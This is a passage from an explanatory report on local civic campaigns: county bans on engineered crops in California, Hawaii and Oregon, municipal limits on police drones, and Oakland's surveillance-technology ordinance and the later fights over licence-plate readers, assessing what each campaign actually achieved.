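| Mendocino | 2004 | Voters | Passed, 57% in favour |
| Trinity | 2004 | Supervisors | Passed |
| Marin | 2004 | Voters | Passed, 62% |
| Humboldt | 2004 | Voters | Failed, 35% |
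| Butte | 2004 | Voters | Failed, 40% |
| San Luis Obispo | 2004 | Voters | Failed, 41% |
| Sonoma | 2005 | Voters | Failed, 45% |
| Santa Cruz | 2006 | Supervisors | Passed |
| Lake | 2008 | Supervisors | Passed, then invalidated |
| Humboldt | 2014 | Voters | Passed |
| Sonoma | 2016 | Voters | Passed, 56% |

Humboldt's first defeat is weak evidence of public opinion, because a drafting error had led even early supporters to call for a "no" vote, according to the Sierra Club's *Northern California mixed on GMO bans*. For the defeats in the other counties, the two sides gave similar explanations. ACSH, a group that favours biotechnology, said the bans failed where local farmers and scientists campaigned against them. Organisers quoted by McCarthy (2006), in *Why Sonoma County's Measure M Failed*, said the industry had learned from Mendocino to keep its logos out of sight and let farmers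 speak. They also complained about advertisements claiming that Sonoma's measure would deprive people of their insulin and cancer drugs. The measure covered only living organisms that could reproduce, and the campaign's director said no drugs of that kind existed.

Farmers were also more likely to fight a ban if they grew engineered crops. Nobody grew them in Mendocino or Marin, and the industry made little effort to fight the ban in Marin. In Lake County, the discovery that farmers were already growing them undid the supervisors' vote. But Sonoma passed its ban in 2016 even though some farmers there grew engineered crops.

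The statewide group was right about the backlash. By 2006, twelve California county governments had passed resolutions supporting genetic engineering, and the legislature was considering a bill to preempt local seed rules. Measure H campaigners helped defeat the bill, but McCarthy reports that fourteen other states had already passed similar laws.

California followed in 2014, barring new local rules on seeds and crops from January 2015 unless the state's agriculture secretary approved them. Humboldt's voters passed their ban two months before the deadline. *A Win for Locals* (Spector, 2016) describes how legislators repealed the restriction in September 2016, just in time for Sonoma's second vote. Spector worked for the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy organisation that wanted the repeal.

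### How the courts struck down Maui's ban

In Maui County, a ban threatened an existing business. Monsanto and another seed company, Agrigenetics, farmed thousands of acres there, growing engineered seed for sale around the world and testing new varieties. A local citizens' group, the SHAKA Movement, backed a ballot measure to stop them. The mayor and county council opposed it, but voters passed it on 4 November 2014.

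The measure was labelled a temporary moratorium but had no end date. The council could lift it only after a study, a public hearing and a two-thirds vote. It set fines of $50,000 a day for repeat offenders. The ban never took effect. Opponents sued nine days after the election, the county agreed not to enforce the ban while the case was pending, and a judge made that agreement binding on 17 November. SHAKA itself had to defend the measure in court.

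Hawaii County had also banned the growing of engineered crops, and Kauai had regulated them along with pesticides. On 18 November 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against all three counties, as Gravel2Gavel's *9th Circuit Holds Hawaii County Ordinances Regulating Genetically-Engineered Plants and Cultivation* reports. Judge Callahan's opinion in *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016) held that federal law preempted only part of Maui's ban and that state law preempted the rest.

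The federal Plant Protection Act overrides a local law if three conditions hold:

1. The local law regulates movement in interstate commerce. The Act counts releasing a plant into the environment as movement, so a ban on test fields qualified.
2. The local law aims to control or keep out a plant pest. SHAKA argued that voters were worried about pesticides and stray pollen, which are different problems. Callahan answered that what mattered was which plants the ban targeted, whatever the reason for it.
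3. The US Department of Agriculture regulates the plant as a pest. It began by treating nearly all engineered plants this way, because developers made nearly all of them with *Agrobacterium*, a microbe on its list of plant pests.

Maui therefore could not ban experimental crops that the department still regulated. But a developer can ask the department to deregulate a plant by showing that it is no more likely to act as a pest than its ordinary counterpart. Once a plant is deregulated, the department has no authority over it, and the Act's preemption clause no longer applies.

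The companies argued that banning these commercial crops would still frustrate the Act's purpose of helping trade in safe plants. Callahan disagreed because Congress had spelled out which local laws it wanted to override, and nothing suggested it meant to take away counties' traditional authority over farmland. Under the companies' reading, a county could restrict ordinary corn but not engineered corn.

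Callahan then considered Hawaii law, under which a county rule is invalid if it covers the same subject as state law, the state's rules are comprehensive, and the legislature meant them to be exclusive. No state statute mentioned engineered crops, but several chapters of state law governed the import, sale, transport and eradication of harmful plants. The state's agriculture department could have applied them to engineered crops if it found those crops harmful. Callahan inferred that the legislature wanted one set of rules for the whole state, so Maui could not ban commercial engineered crops either. The state had made no rules about engineered pollen contaminating other farms, a main concern of the ban's supporters.

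The Ninth Circuit also covers California and Oregon. Under its reading of federal law, counties there can ban commercial engineered crops if their state allows it.

### Oregon's exception

In October 2013, while campaigns were under way in several counties, Oregon's legislature passed Senate Bill 863, which explicitly reserved the regulation of seeds and seed products to the state. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Jackson County exemption from ORS 633.738* (2013) covered any local measure that had qualified for the ballot by 31 January 2013 and that voters approved on 20 May 2014. Only Jackson County's measure met both conditions. Volunteers there had submitted more than 6,700 signatures on 2 January 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *Jackson County Genetically Modified Organism Ban, Measure 15-119 (May 2014)*.

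Campaigners in neighbouring Josephine County worked with Jackson's but filed their signatures late in 2013. Both counties approved bans on the same day in May 2014. The Northwest News Network's *Group Wants Lawmakers To Allow Local Bans On Genetically Engineered Crops* (2017) reports that Jackson's ban took effect, while Josephine's was never enforced. The outcomes differed because the two measures had qualified for the ballot at different times.

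### Did the surviving bans change farming?

After the November 2016 election, six California counties had bans: Mendocino, Marin, Trinity, Humboldt, Santa Cruz and Sonoma, according to KQED's *GMO Crops Headed for Ban in Sonoma County*. Jackson County's ban was also in force in early 2017.

Mendocino's ban did not change what farmers were doing. It might have kept out later products such as engineered grapevines or wine yeast, but the county was badly prepared to enforce it. Ten days after the vote, state officials told county agricultural commissioners that they could not enforce such bans under state authority, and for years nobody wrote enforcement procedures. After a grower outside the county showed interest in engineered canola, the founders pressed a new commissioner to act. He told Pechlaner in 2009 that the ordinance gave him no right to enter a suspect's land, no process for hearing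 the accused and no clear grounds for opening an investigation.

Sonoma offers better evidence that bans affected farming, because some growers there had to give up engineered crops. They could finish the season first, according to AgWeb's *Calif. Ballot Measure Creates Largest GMO-Free Zone in U.S*. Maui's ban would have disrupted far more farming than any of the Californian bans, so the seed companies had a strong reason to go to court.

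Measure H also contributed indirectly to a statewide California law. Californians for GE-Free Agriculture learned how to lobby the state legislature while fighting the preemption bill, then pushed for a bill of its own. The law that passed in 2008 protects farmers from liability when small amounts of a patented engineered plant turn up in their fields without their knowledge. Early drafts would also have required growers to disclose where engineered crops were and made manufacturers pay for contamination. Legislators dropped both provisions during negotiations, and the group's director called the law "only a tiny sliver" of what the group wanted.

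## What did local campaigns against drones achieve?

Counties used their authority over farmland to ban engineered crops, but cities have no comparable authority over the air. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, to open it to civilian drones by September 2015. Many police departments already had FAA permission to fly small drones with cameras. By February 2013 lawmakers in at least eleven states were considering restrictions, according to HeraldNet's *Mayor ends Seattle police drone efforts*. Campaigners in a few cities and towns wanted local restrictions.

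### Charlottesville's two drafts

The best-known campaign took place in Charlottesville, a Virginia university city of about 43,500 people. In January 2013 John Whitehead, president of the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties organisation in the area, sent local officials a draft resolution. It called on Congress and the state legislature to keep information gathered by drones out of court and to forbid weapons on drones, but did not commit the city itself to anything.

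David Swanson, a local anti-war activist, wanted more. Under his draft, the city would have created a local ordinance and told the federal government to end extrajudicial killing. Swanson was campaign coordinator for the online group RootsAction, a paid job, so he was not a typical volunteer, though the few residents who spoke alongside him may have been.

In January, three of the five councillors, Dave Norris, Dede Smith and Mayor Satyendra Huja, agreed to put a resolution on the February agenda. The Daily Progress' *Anti-Drone Fight Comes to City, Albemarle* quotes Norris citing Whitehead's letter to explain his interest. Another councillor, Kathy Galvin, said nobody had raised the subject before that night.

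Swanson (2013) says that in the weeks that followed he asked people to phone and email the councillors and wrote a column for the local paper. He also held an event outside City Hall with a giant model drone, which got him onto two television channels. Supporters of the campaign filled the council chamber on 4 February, and no organised lobby for drones ever appeared.

The official agenda included Swanson's draft, but the council worked from Whitehead's. Norris and Smith wanted to ban the city from buying drones. Kristin Szakos objected that the fire department might need one someday, and Huja was willing to pass Whitehead's text unchanged. Norris and Smith needed Huja's vote, and he agreed to two additions, one about a state moratorium and one about the city's own conduct. The resolution passed 3–2, with Galvin and Szakos against.

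### What the resolution said

Many readers outside Charlottesville learned that the city had banned drones. The Los Angeles Times' *City in Virginia passes anti-drone resolution* reported that the city had ordered a two-year citywide moratorium on their use. The Christian Science Monitor's *States consider drone bans* called the measure the nation's first anti-drone law and said the moratorium applied in "local airspace".

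Both reports were wrong. In the text that Swanson published, the council "endorses the proposal for a two year moratorium on drones" in Virginia, a measure only the state could impose. It then "calls on" Congress and the state legislature to pass the two laws Whitehead wanted. Huja told the Los Angeles Times, "We can only make resolutions, so that's what we did."

Only the last clause concerned the city. In it, the council "pledges to abstain from similar uses with city-owned, leased, or borrowed drones". "Similar uses" refers to the two mentioned just before, offering information from drones in court and flying drones built to harm people. Swanson read the pledge more broadly, as a promise not to use drones for surveillance or assault. On either reading, the city could still buy a drone and fly it over a fire, and private owners could fly theirs as before. The pledge also carried no penalty,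 so it depended on later councils choosing to honour it.

### Did the city influence the state?

Two months later Virginia imposed a two-year moratorium on police drones. Charlottesville is very unlikely to deserve credit for it, given the dates in LegiScan's *VA HB2012* (2013), a record of the bill's progress.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Delegate Ben Cline offers the moratorium bill |
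| 30 January | A House subcommittee backs it, 7–2 |
| 1 February | The full committee backs it, 9–4 |
| 4 February | Charlottesville's council votes, after 11 p.m. |
| 5 February | The House passes the bill, 83–16 |
| 18 February | The Senate passes its own version, 40–0 |
| 3 April | The governor signs the final version |

The city's vote cannot have put the moratorium on the state's agenda, because the bill had cleared its House committee three days before the council voted. Swanson says residents first addressed the council on 7 January, two days before Cline offered the bill, but the council had taken no position by then. The city could still have helped the bill pass, but the margins were so wide that its support could have made little difference. Even Swanson reported that the moratorium had already got through committees in both chambers.

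The influence ran mostly from the state to the city, because the council was endorsing a proposal that legislators had already made. There is stronger evidence that the ACLU of Virginia helped, since it campaigned for the bill with two Republican delegates and a Democratic senator, and Cline credited a broad coalition.

In Charlottesville, the same three councillors who agreed to the agenda item in January voted for the resolution in February. Swanson's publicity may have kept their support, but it did not win over either of the other two councillors. Whitehead's letter and the residents' first speeches probably mattered more, because they came before the three had committed.

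### What Virginia enacted

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 755* (2013) placed a moratorium on drone use by state and local police and regulatory agencies from 1 July 2013 to 1 July 2015. It allowed exceptions for emergencies, such as an alert for an abducted child, and did not cover university research or some National Guard work. It also required the state's criminal justice department to write protocols for police drones.

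When the moratorium expired, legislators replaced it with a rule requiring police and regulators to get a search warrant to fly a drone, apart from listed exceptions (LegiScan, *VA SB1301*, 2015). The ACLU branch counted only eleven states with such a rule (*Warrant Requirement for Drone Usage Now Law*, 2015).

Virginia's law now also excludes evidence that officials gather by flying a drone illegally, and it bans armed drones almost everywhere in the state. These provisions resemble the two requests in Charlottesville's resolution, though the city had wanted all drone information kept out of court. The resemblance is weak evidence that the resolution influenced the law, because legislators had filed bills to regulate drones before the council voted, and the Rutherford Institute was making its case directly to the public.

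### Seattle's grounded drones

Seattle's police used a federal grant to buy two drones for $41,000 each. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, the police had to apologise to the city council, which had not known about the drones. Residents then turned out in large numbers at a town hall meeting to denounce the plan. The police promised to write guidelines with the ACLU's Washington branch, but they were also trying to buy two more drones.

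Seattle's mayor, Mike McGinn, ended the city's police drone programme on 7 February 2013, three days after the Charlottesville vote. The dispute in Seattle had been going on for months, so the timing is weak evidence that Charlottesville influenced his decision.

The protests probably did cause McGinn's decision. The police had the equipment, the money and months of training, and no court or state law prevented them from going ahead. KUOW's *Seattle Grounds Police Drones Program* notes that McGinn was running for re-election, which helps explain why public anger influenced him. A councillor, Bruce Harrell, asked why the mayor had waited until after so much training and public testimony. It is harder to divide the credit among the protesters, because unorganised residents and professional advocates both objected.

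The mayor made the decision by order, without an ordinance. McGinn said the drones would go back to the vendor, but a police letter in MuckRock's *Drone Documents (Seattle Police Department)* (2014) confirms that the department still had them a year later. The police had, however, stopped flying them. In *We Drone't Want Any Misunderstanding* (2013), the Seattle Police Department wrote that it had no plans to restart the programme and supported new council legislation on surveillance technology.

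### Iowa City's petition

The campaign in Iowa City began over traffic cameras, which the council voted 4–3 to allow in February 2012. Two residents, Aleksey Gurtovoy and Martha Hampel, spent six months the following autumn and winter collecting signatures against the cameras. Their proposed ordinance also covered automatic licence-plate readers and drones, although The Gazette reported that the council had only ever considered red-light cameras.

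The petitioners needed signatures from 2,500 registered voters and said they had filed 3,322. At one stage the city found the petition about 400 valid signatures short, and Hampel decided to collect three times that many. A valid petition would force the council to either adopt the ordinance or put it to the voters.

The city attorney then ruled that the part of the petition about cameras had come too late, and the ACLU of Iowa said it might sue if the city did not let the whole petition proceed. City staff advised the council to adopt all three bans anyway. The city could not install cameras for at least a year, because the state was still writing rules for them, and the council could reconsider the ordinance after two years.

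The Iowa City council adopted the traffic surveillance law 7–0 on 18 June 2013. Hennigan (2013), in *Iowa City passes what may be unique traffic surveillance law*, reports that four of the seven members still supported red-light cameras. One of them, Terry Dickens, had said he would be the first to bring them back after two years.

This is strong evidence that the petition caused the vote, since to avoid a legal fight a majority voted against its own preference. The ACLU's threat also contributed, and the concession was easier because the city lost little by waiting. The drone clause was even easier to concede because the city had no plans to use drones.

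That clause was also narrow. The Iowa City ordinance, as School Bus Fleet quotes it, barred the city from using a drone "for the enforcement of a qualified traffic law violation" unless an officer at the scene saw the offence and issued the ticket in person. It did not stop the police from using a drone to watch a demonstration or follow a suspect, although Cityview (2013) had reported that Iowa City was about to become one of the first American cities to ban drones.

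### Drone hunting in Deer Trail

In Deer Trail, a Colorado town of about 550 people, Phillip Steel proposed licences to shoot down drones. A licence would cost $25, and the town would pay $100 to a licensed hunter who brought in identifiable pieces of a drone. He gathered 28 signatures in 2013, enough under state law to require town officials to formally consider the idea, according to MPR News' *FAA warns public against shooting guns at drones* (2013). The FAA warned that anyone who shot at a drone could face prosecution or a civil claim.

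Steel talked about property rights, while some of his neighbours hoped for tourists and permit fees. The proposal for drone-hunting licences reached the ballot in 2014, and 73 percent of voters rejected it. Turnout was 188 according to the Associated Press, in CBS News' *Deer Trail Votes Down Drone-Hunting Licenses* (2014), and 181 according to the Denver Post.

Deer Trail shows that a proposal can get onto a very small town's agenda with little effort and, if it is strange, attract a lot of outside attention. That attention did not make the measure more likely to pass. Even if it had passed, shooting at a drone would have remained a federal crime.

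### What can a city regulate?

When Charlottesville's council dropped Swanson's local ordinance, Smith explained that "we don't own the air". Four years later, a federal court examined the question of local authority over airspace in a dispute over an ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts.

In December 2016, the city council of Newton, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance to protect residents' privacy from drones of all kinds. Michael Singer, a resident and certified drone pilot, challenged four of its provisions. Judge William Young of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down all four in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017).

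| Newton's rule | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owners must register drones with the city clerk | Fell | The FAA reserves registration to itself unless it agrees otherwise, and Newton had not asked |
| No flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission | Fell | Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so this left them almost nowhere to fly |
| No flights over city land without the city's permission | Fell | It had no height limit, and together with the rule on private land it amounted to a ban |
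| No flights beyond the operator's sight | Fell | The FAA has its own rule on this and can grant waivers |
| No surveillance or intrusion where people can reasonably expect privacy | Stands | Singer did not challenge it |

Singer had argued that federal law barred cities from regulating drones at all. Young disagreed, because the FAA itself had written that state or local government might handle some drone matters best. He instead considered whether each rule obstructed federal aims or conflicted with federal regulations. Greenberg and Long (2017), in *Local Drone Law Preempted in first of its kind ruling*, caution that the decision therefore does not invalidate every local drone law. The decision also did not settle how close to the ground federal airspace extends.

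The case helps explain why a city has more freedom to regulate its own police drones, although it did not involve any. The FAA guidance that Young quoted lists "law enforcement operations", along with zoning, privacy and trespass, among matters that federal rules generally do not cover. A city that forbids its police to fly drones is directing its own employees and deciding how to spend its money. Such a ban leaves all other pilots free to fly, whereas Newton had tried to control every pilot.

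Smith's remark was therefore a good reason to avoid a citywide flight ban, but it did not count against the ban on city purchases that she and Norris favoured. The experts who told The Christian Science Monitor that local drone laws could only be symbolic had missed this distinction.

State law can still override a city's drone rules. *DDIC*, a list of drone laws from NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, shows that Virginia later barred localities from regulating privately owned drones, though localities may set rules for take-offs and landings on property they own.

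### Police drones in 2025 and 2026

Virginia's warrant requirement was still in force in August 2026, but it had eleven exceptions. The Code of Virginia's *Use of unmanned aircraft systems by public bodies; search warrant required* allows police, for example, to fly drones without a warrant to relieve an immediate danger to someone, record a crash scene or find a person fleeing from them. Legislators have amended the law in four different years since 2015.

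In 2026 legislators went further and approved warrantless flights to watch over officers at incidents and to look for people on public property while an officer is on the way. VPAP's *HB1219* (2026) records votes of 97–0 in the House and 40–0 in the Senate. Under the bill's reenactment clause, the new exceptions take effect only if the legislature passes them again. The August text of the law did not include them.

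That bill reflects a change in how police use drones. Many departments now keep them in docking stations around a city and launch them in response to emergency calls, so video of the scene arrives before officers do. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, a drone can take off within 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Portland, Oregon, began a pilot in 2025. Newport Beach, California, approved a $4.5 million expansion in September 2026, the city council in Birmingham, Alabama, advanced a programme in November, and Tucson launched one in December.

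Local opposition has had some success against these programmes. In July 2026 a free 75-day drone trial in Minneapolis failed on a 6–6 council vote. sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026) reports that residents filled an overflow room and submitted 165 pages of written testimony. They objected to surveillance, the police department's past abuses, and the manufacturer's ties to the Israeli military and federal immigration enforcement. Because the vote was tied, pressure on a single councillor could have decided it, but the result alone does not show whether any councillor changed their mind.

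Two months later, neighbouring St. Paul halted an expansion of its own programme, according to *St. Paul Leaders Halt Expansion of Police Drone Program* (2026). The New Orleans council instead let the police go ahead with their expansion plans but unanimously required quarterly public reports on drone use, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

Of the local limits from 2013, only Iowa City's has a clear counterpart in force today, in state law. In 2014 Iowa banned the state and its localities from using drones for traffic enforcement. The ban lacks Iowa City's exception for an officer at the scene, and it is still in the 2026 code. The city's own drone clause has had little effect since. Charlottesville's pledge had no expiry date, but Virginia's warrant law now restricts the city's police far more. McGinn's order in Seattle could bind the police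 only as long as a mayor wanted it to. The legislation Seattle police endorsed in spring 2013 was an early example of a different approach, the surveillance ordinance, which can cover drones along with other equipment.

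## How did a volunteer group in Oakland change surveillance law, and did the change last?

In 2018 Oakland, California, passed an ordinance that requires city agencies to get public review and council approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The volunteers who campaigned for it had come together five years earlier to stop a single project.

### A port project spreads to the city

In 2008 the Port of Oakland received a federal antiterrorism grant that helped fund the development of the Domain Awareness Center, where staff could watch and analyse data from cameras and other sensors. Officials first described it as covering only the port and its airport, according to KQED, but by 2013 it had become a joint project with the city.

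The larger version would have drawn on more than 700 cameras, some in schools and public housing. It would also have used gunshot detectors, facial recognition software and automated licence-plate readers (cameras that log the plate, time and place of every passing car). CityLab puts the cost at $11 million.

The city wanted the center partly because violent crime had been rising since 2005. An emergency services official also told the council that it would help with wildfires, earthquakes and everyday crime as well as terrorism.

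### How the council changed its mind

The city formally accepted federal money for the center in July 2013, a month after newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on surveillance by the National Security Agency. The Oakland Privacy Working Group first met that July. Its founders were activists from Occupy Oakland, the local branch of the 2011 protests against economic inequality, and they expected the group to be temporary.

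Brian Hofer, who became the group's best-known member, joined in January 2014 after reading about the center in the *East Bay Express*, a local weekly. He had no political connections but was meeting with council members within weeks, according to an extract from Cyrus Farivar's book *Habeas Data* in the San Francisco Public Press.

By then the group had obtained thousands of the city's internal documents through public records requests. Hofer told EFF that none of them discussed fighting crime, although officials were promoting the center as a crime-fighting tool, and that some discussed Occupy Oakland. The *East Bay Express* reported that political protest was, according to city emails, "a major reason for building the new system". CityLab goes further and calls spying on protesters the real purpose. The emails are good evidence that officials had protests in mind, but they don't prove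 that the talk of earthquakes was a pretence.

The group also recruited allies, including a mosque, activists against police violence and a mayoral campaign, and filled the council chamber with opponents. On 4 March 2014 the council confined the center to the port and airport. It also ruled out facial recognition and plate readers and barred the center from keeping data, according to *How the Fight to Stop Oakland's Domain Awareness Center Laid the Groundwork* (Hofer, 2016).

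Farivar thinks that a month before Snowden's disclosures, the project would have gone through without even a mention in the local paper. That is plausible, but the city still took the money in July, after the disclosures. Over the next eight months, the volunteers found documents that connected the national scandal to surveillance in Oakland, and the council reversed itself. The campaign therefore probably caused the reversal, with help from Snowden's disclosures. Oakland was also unusually receptive, because the FBI had worked with its police to spy on the Black Panthers and later on Occupy.

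Most of this account comes from people who took part. One of them, Hofer, conceded that the group was "obviously way too small to have a dramatic impact by ourselves". Before it was fully up and running, its members had sent what he called SOS calls to the ACLU, EFF and the National Lawyers Guild. He advises other small groups to bring in professionals early enough to slow a project down, which gives volunteers time to request records and find allies.

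### Reading the agendas

After 2014 the group, now called Oakland Privacy, looked for surveillance purchases elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. California law requires local governments to post their agendas in advance. Seven or eight volunteers divided up the region's councils and committees and read the agendas. Hofer said this took him about half an hour a week.

The volunteers often checked the consent calendar, a list of routine items that a council approves in a single vote without debate. Hofer said almost everything he had worked on started there, and that most elected officials did not know what the surveillance equipment could do. When the volunteers spotted a purchase, they alerted local residents and went with them to see their council member, since officials tended to ask outsiders why they had come.

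Sometimes a few questions were enough to postpone a vote. In Alameda County, officials delayed a decision on a Stingray, a device that imitates a phone tower to locate mobile phones, after the group pointed out that it could also intercept the content of calls. This approach required few resources and suited a small group, but it mainly got an item onto the agenda for debate, and officials still made the decision.

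### From a committee to an ordinance

When the council cut back the center in 2014, it also set up a temporary committee to write privacy rules for what remained. The members included Hofer, other residents, and representatives of the ACLU and EFF. The work took about a year, partly because they could find few examples to copy. In June 2015 the council unanimously adopted their policy, which limited the center to emergencies such as fires, earthquakes and bomb threats. In January 2016, Hofer said he knew of no occasion when the city had used the center.

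The committee also recommended a permanent body, and Oakland Privacy lobbied for one. In January 2016 the council created the Privacy Advisory Commission, with nine unpaid members and Hofer as chair. Its members in 2017 included a law professor, a former Oakland police officer, a young Muslim organiser and the 85-year-old founder of a computer users' group.

Oakland's volunteers asked for the commission and then took some of its seats, whereas Cambridge's city manager had designed that city's review board himself. This makes Oakland one of the clearest cases of a small group winning structural change.

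Oakland's police had used Stingrays since 2006, but a deputy chief first explained them in public at the commission's second meeting, according to The Oaklandside. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement between the police and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which the council later ended.

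Credit for the wording of the 2018 ordinance is harder to assign. ACLU of Northern California's *With DAC Vote, Oakland Shows How Surveillance Reform Begins at Home* describes a model law, the Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance, that the ACLU had published by mid-2015. Oakland's law has the same name and a similar procedure. The ACLU's lawyers probably supplied the template, while the volunteers kept pushing for the law and had members on the commission that would apply it.

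### What an agency must do before it buys

Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance* and EFF's reports describe the steps that follow when the Oakland police want a new kind of camera.

1. The department writes a policy on how it will use the camera. It must do this even if the camera costs the city nothing. That matters because federal grants, like the one behind the Domain Awareness Center, can let police acquire equipment without asking the council for money.
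2. The commission questions the department in public and makes a recommendation. It considers whether the benefits outweigh the costs and whether the policy protects civil liberties.
3. The council gives notice, hears public comment and votes. It can ignore the commission's advice.
4. If the council approves, the department reports every year on how it used the camera, what it achieved and whether anyone broke the policy. The commission can then recommend changes or an end to its use.

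The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids secrecy agreements with vendors. Anyone may sue the city for breaking it, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the city.

### Copies, and bans on facial recognition

Other cities in the area acted before Oakland. EFF reported in spring 2018 that community campaigns in Berkeley and Davis had already succeeded that year. Members of Oakland Privacy had been working on ordinances with at least seven local governments. But the ACLU was also running a national campaign for such laws, so the volunteers deserve only part of the credit for the laws' spread.

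In May 2019 San Francisco passed its own ordinance and became the first American city to ban its agencies from using facial recognition. Oakland followed that summer with an amendment that Hofer and another commissioner had proposed. The ACLU supported both bans. CityLab credits the Oakland commission with helping to bring about both, but its evidence is much clearer for Oakland, where commissioners wrote the proposal, than for San Francisco, where a city supervisor introduced the ban.

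The bans took little away from the police, because neither city's department was using facial recognition. San Francisco's had stopped testing it in 2017. Forbidding a tool is usually easier before a department depends on it, as Iowa City's council found with drones. The bans also left private landlords free to use the software, and a member of Oakland Privacy pointed out that police could send ordinary video elsewhere for analysis.

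Some similar limits did not last. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it for investigations of violent crime in July 2022. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without specific legislative permission, then granted that permission, with conditions, a year later. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which weakened the city's approval process by letting police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it.

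Berkeley's ordinance still had some effect in 2026. That March, it brought a proposed contract with Flock Safety, the country's best-known seller of license plate readers, before the city council, which postponed a decision (Wilson, 2026, *Surveillance Technology Procurement*).

### What the commission could not enforce

The most serious test of Oakland's own law came from license plate readers that the police already had. Hofer had been asking since 2019 for records of how officers used them. Although he chaired the city's commission, the department told him to file a public records request, and then did not hand everything over. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to produce the documents.

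Some of them arrived that August. The Oaklandside reports that the police were keeping scans for two years, although their policy limit was six months, and were giving the FBI access that the policy did not allow. The police admitted that they had carried out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. In September, Hofer sued the city under the clause that lets anyone sue, both as a private citizen and as director of Secure Justice, a nonprofit.

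Two commissioners had privately asked Hofer whether they should resign. The commissioners were volunteers with day jobs, and they had no lawyer or investigator of their own. Seattle's privacy programme, by comparison, had a staff of 18, three of whom worked full-time on its surveillance ordinance. Oakland's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, blamed misunderstandings and denied that anyone was deliberately obstructing the commission. Whoever was right, the commission could not check what the police told it. The volunteers had won a good law, but the city had not paid anyone to make sure the police followed it. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general who had access to the data.

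### Oakland chooses Flock

Flock's cameras reached Oakland in 2024 through the California Highway Patrol, a state agency, which contracted for 480 of them in the city and on nearby highways. Oakland's police got access to the data through a three-year agreement with the patrol. In 2025 the police proposed their own $2.25 million contract. It would keep about 290 plate readers running, add 40 cameras that officers could steer and watch live, and connect private security cameras to the same system.

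Opponents feared that federal agents would use the data to find immigrants or people seeking abortions. The ordinance gave them several chances to object.

| Date | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Privacy Advisory Commission | 4–2 against |
| 18 November 2025 | Council's public safety committee | 2–2, so the proposal stalled |
| 16 December 2025 | Full council | 7–1 in favour |

More than 100 people signed up to speak at the November meeting, nearly all of them opponents, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). Hofer, by then a former commissioner, had sued the city again the day before, alleging that police had failed to stop agencies outside California from accessing the data. But another committee then sent the proposal straight to the full council, which surprised many people, according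 to the Piedmont Exedra.

The contract had organised supporters too. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) names Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, among them. Police said the cameras had led to 98 arrests since July 2024. The department had 509 officers, while a study for the city had recommended 877. One council member who described herself as a sceptic said Oakland needed the cameras anyway.

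Oakland Privacy's process survived, but its side lost the vote on the contract. The opponents probably influenced the terms, since the council added further limits on sharing data with other states and required five independent audits over two years. Two council members proposed those changes, including Rowena Brown, who had voted against the contract in committee.

By late August 2026 the city still had not signed the contract. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer said that nobody seemed to know why, though some suspected the city was waiting for the outcome of litigation. If so, Hofer's lawsuit may have delayed the contract, which the commission had been unable to stop. The police had not added the 40 new cameras, but they were probably still using the existing ones through the state agreement.

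Oakland's cameras recorded about 638 million licence plates in 2025, according to the same interview. Residents know this figure only because the ordinance requires annual reports. The commission was still meeting in September 2026, when its agenda included agreements that govern how Oakland officers work with federal drug and firearms agents (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Special Meeting Agenda*, 2026).

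### The campaigns to end plate-reader contracts

Elsewhere, hundreds of local governments were dropping their license plate readers. Published counts differ mainly because they cover different periods and are based on different definitions of what counts as dropping them.

| Source | Period | What it includes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | February 2025 to the end of the year | Flock programmes ended, cancelled or rejected | At least 23 |
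| Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | Flock contracts ended, suspended or not renewed | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | Contracts with any plate-reader company cancelled or not renewed | 284 |

The best count comes from the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over plate readers in two cities. Its database leaves out governments that only paused their cameras or switched to another company, and it gives a date and a source for each entry. The *Flock Termination Tracker* from Secure Justice, Hofer's nonprofit, is looser because it includes suspensions.

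Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so even 284 endings would be less than 6 percent. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports a spokesperson's claim that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Secure Justice's count of 165 endings in the first eight months of the year, which would imply about 1,650 new partnerships. Flock had reported signing 800 contracts by the autumn of 2025. The company may be counting only contracts that ran out as non-renewals, but it did not publish the numbers.

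Some cancellations look like clear wins for residents. In Scarsdale, New York, a few residents organised a petition that more than 400 people signed, and the village ended its contract in August 2025 (King, 2025). In Lafayette, Colorado, the council voted 5–1 to stop funding its cameras after residents campaigned to remove them. Many other officials gave different reasons. Officials in Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut", and Maries County, Missouri, left after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. About a third of the database's 30 entries for October 2026 mention objections from residents or the public. That share is at best a rough guide to residents' influence, since officials may leave out pressure that influenced them or cite public concern to justify a decision they had already made.

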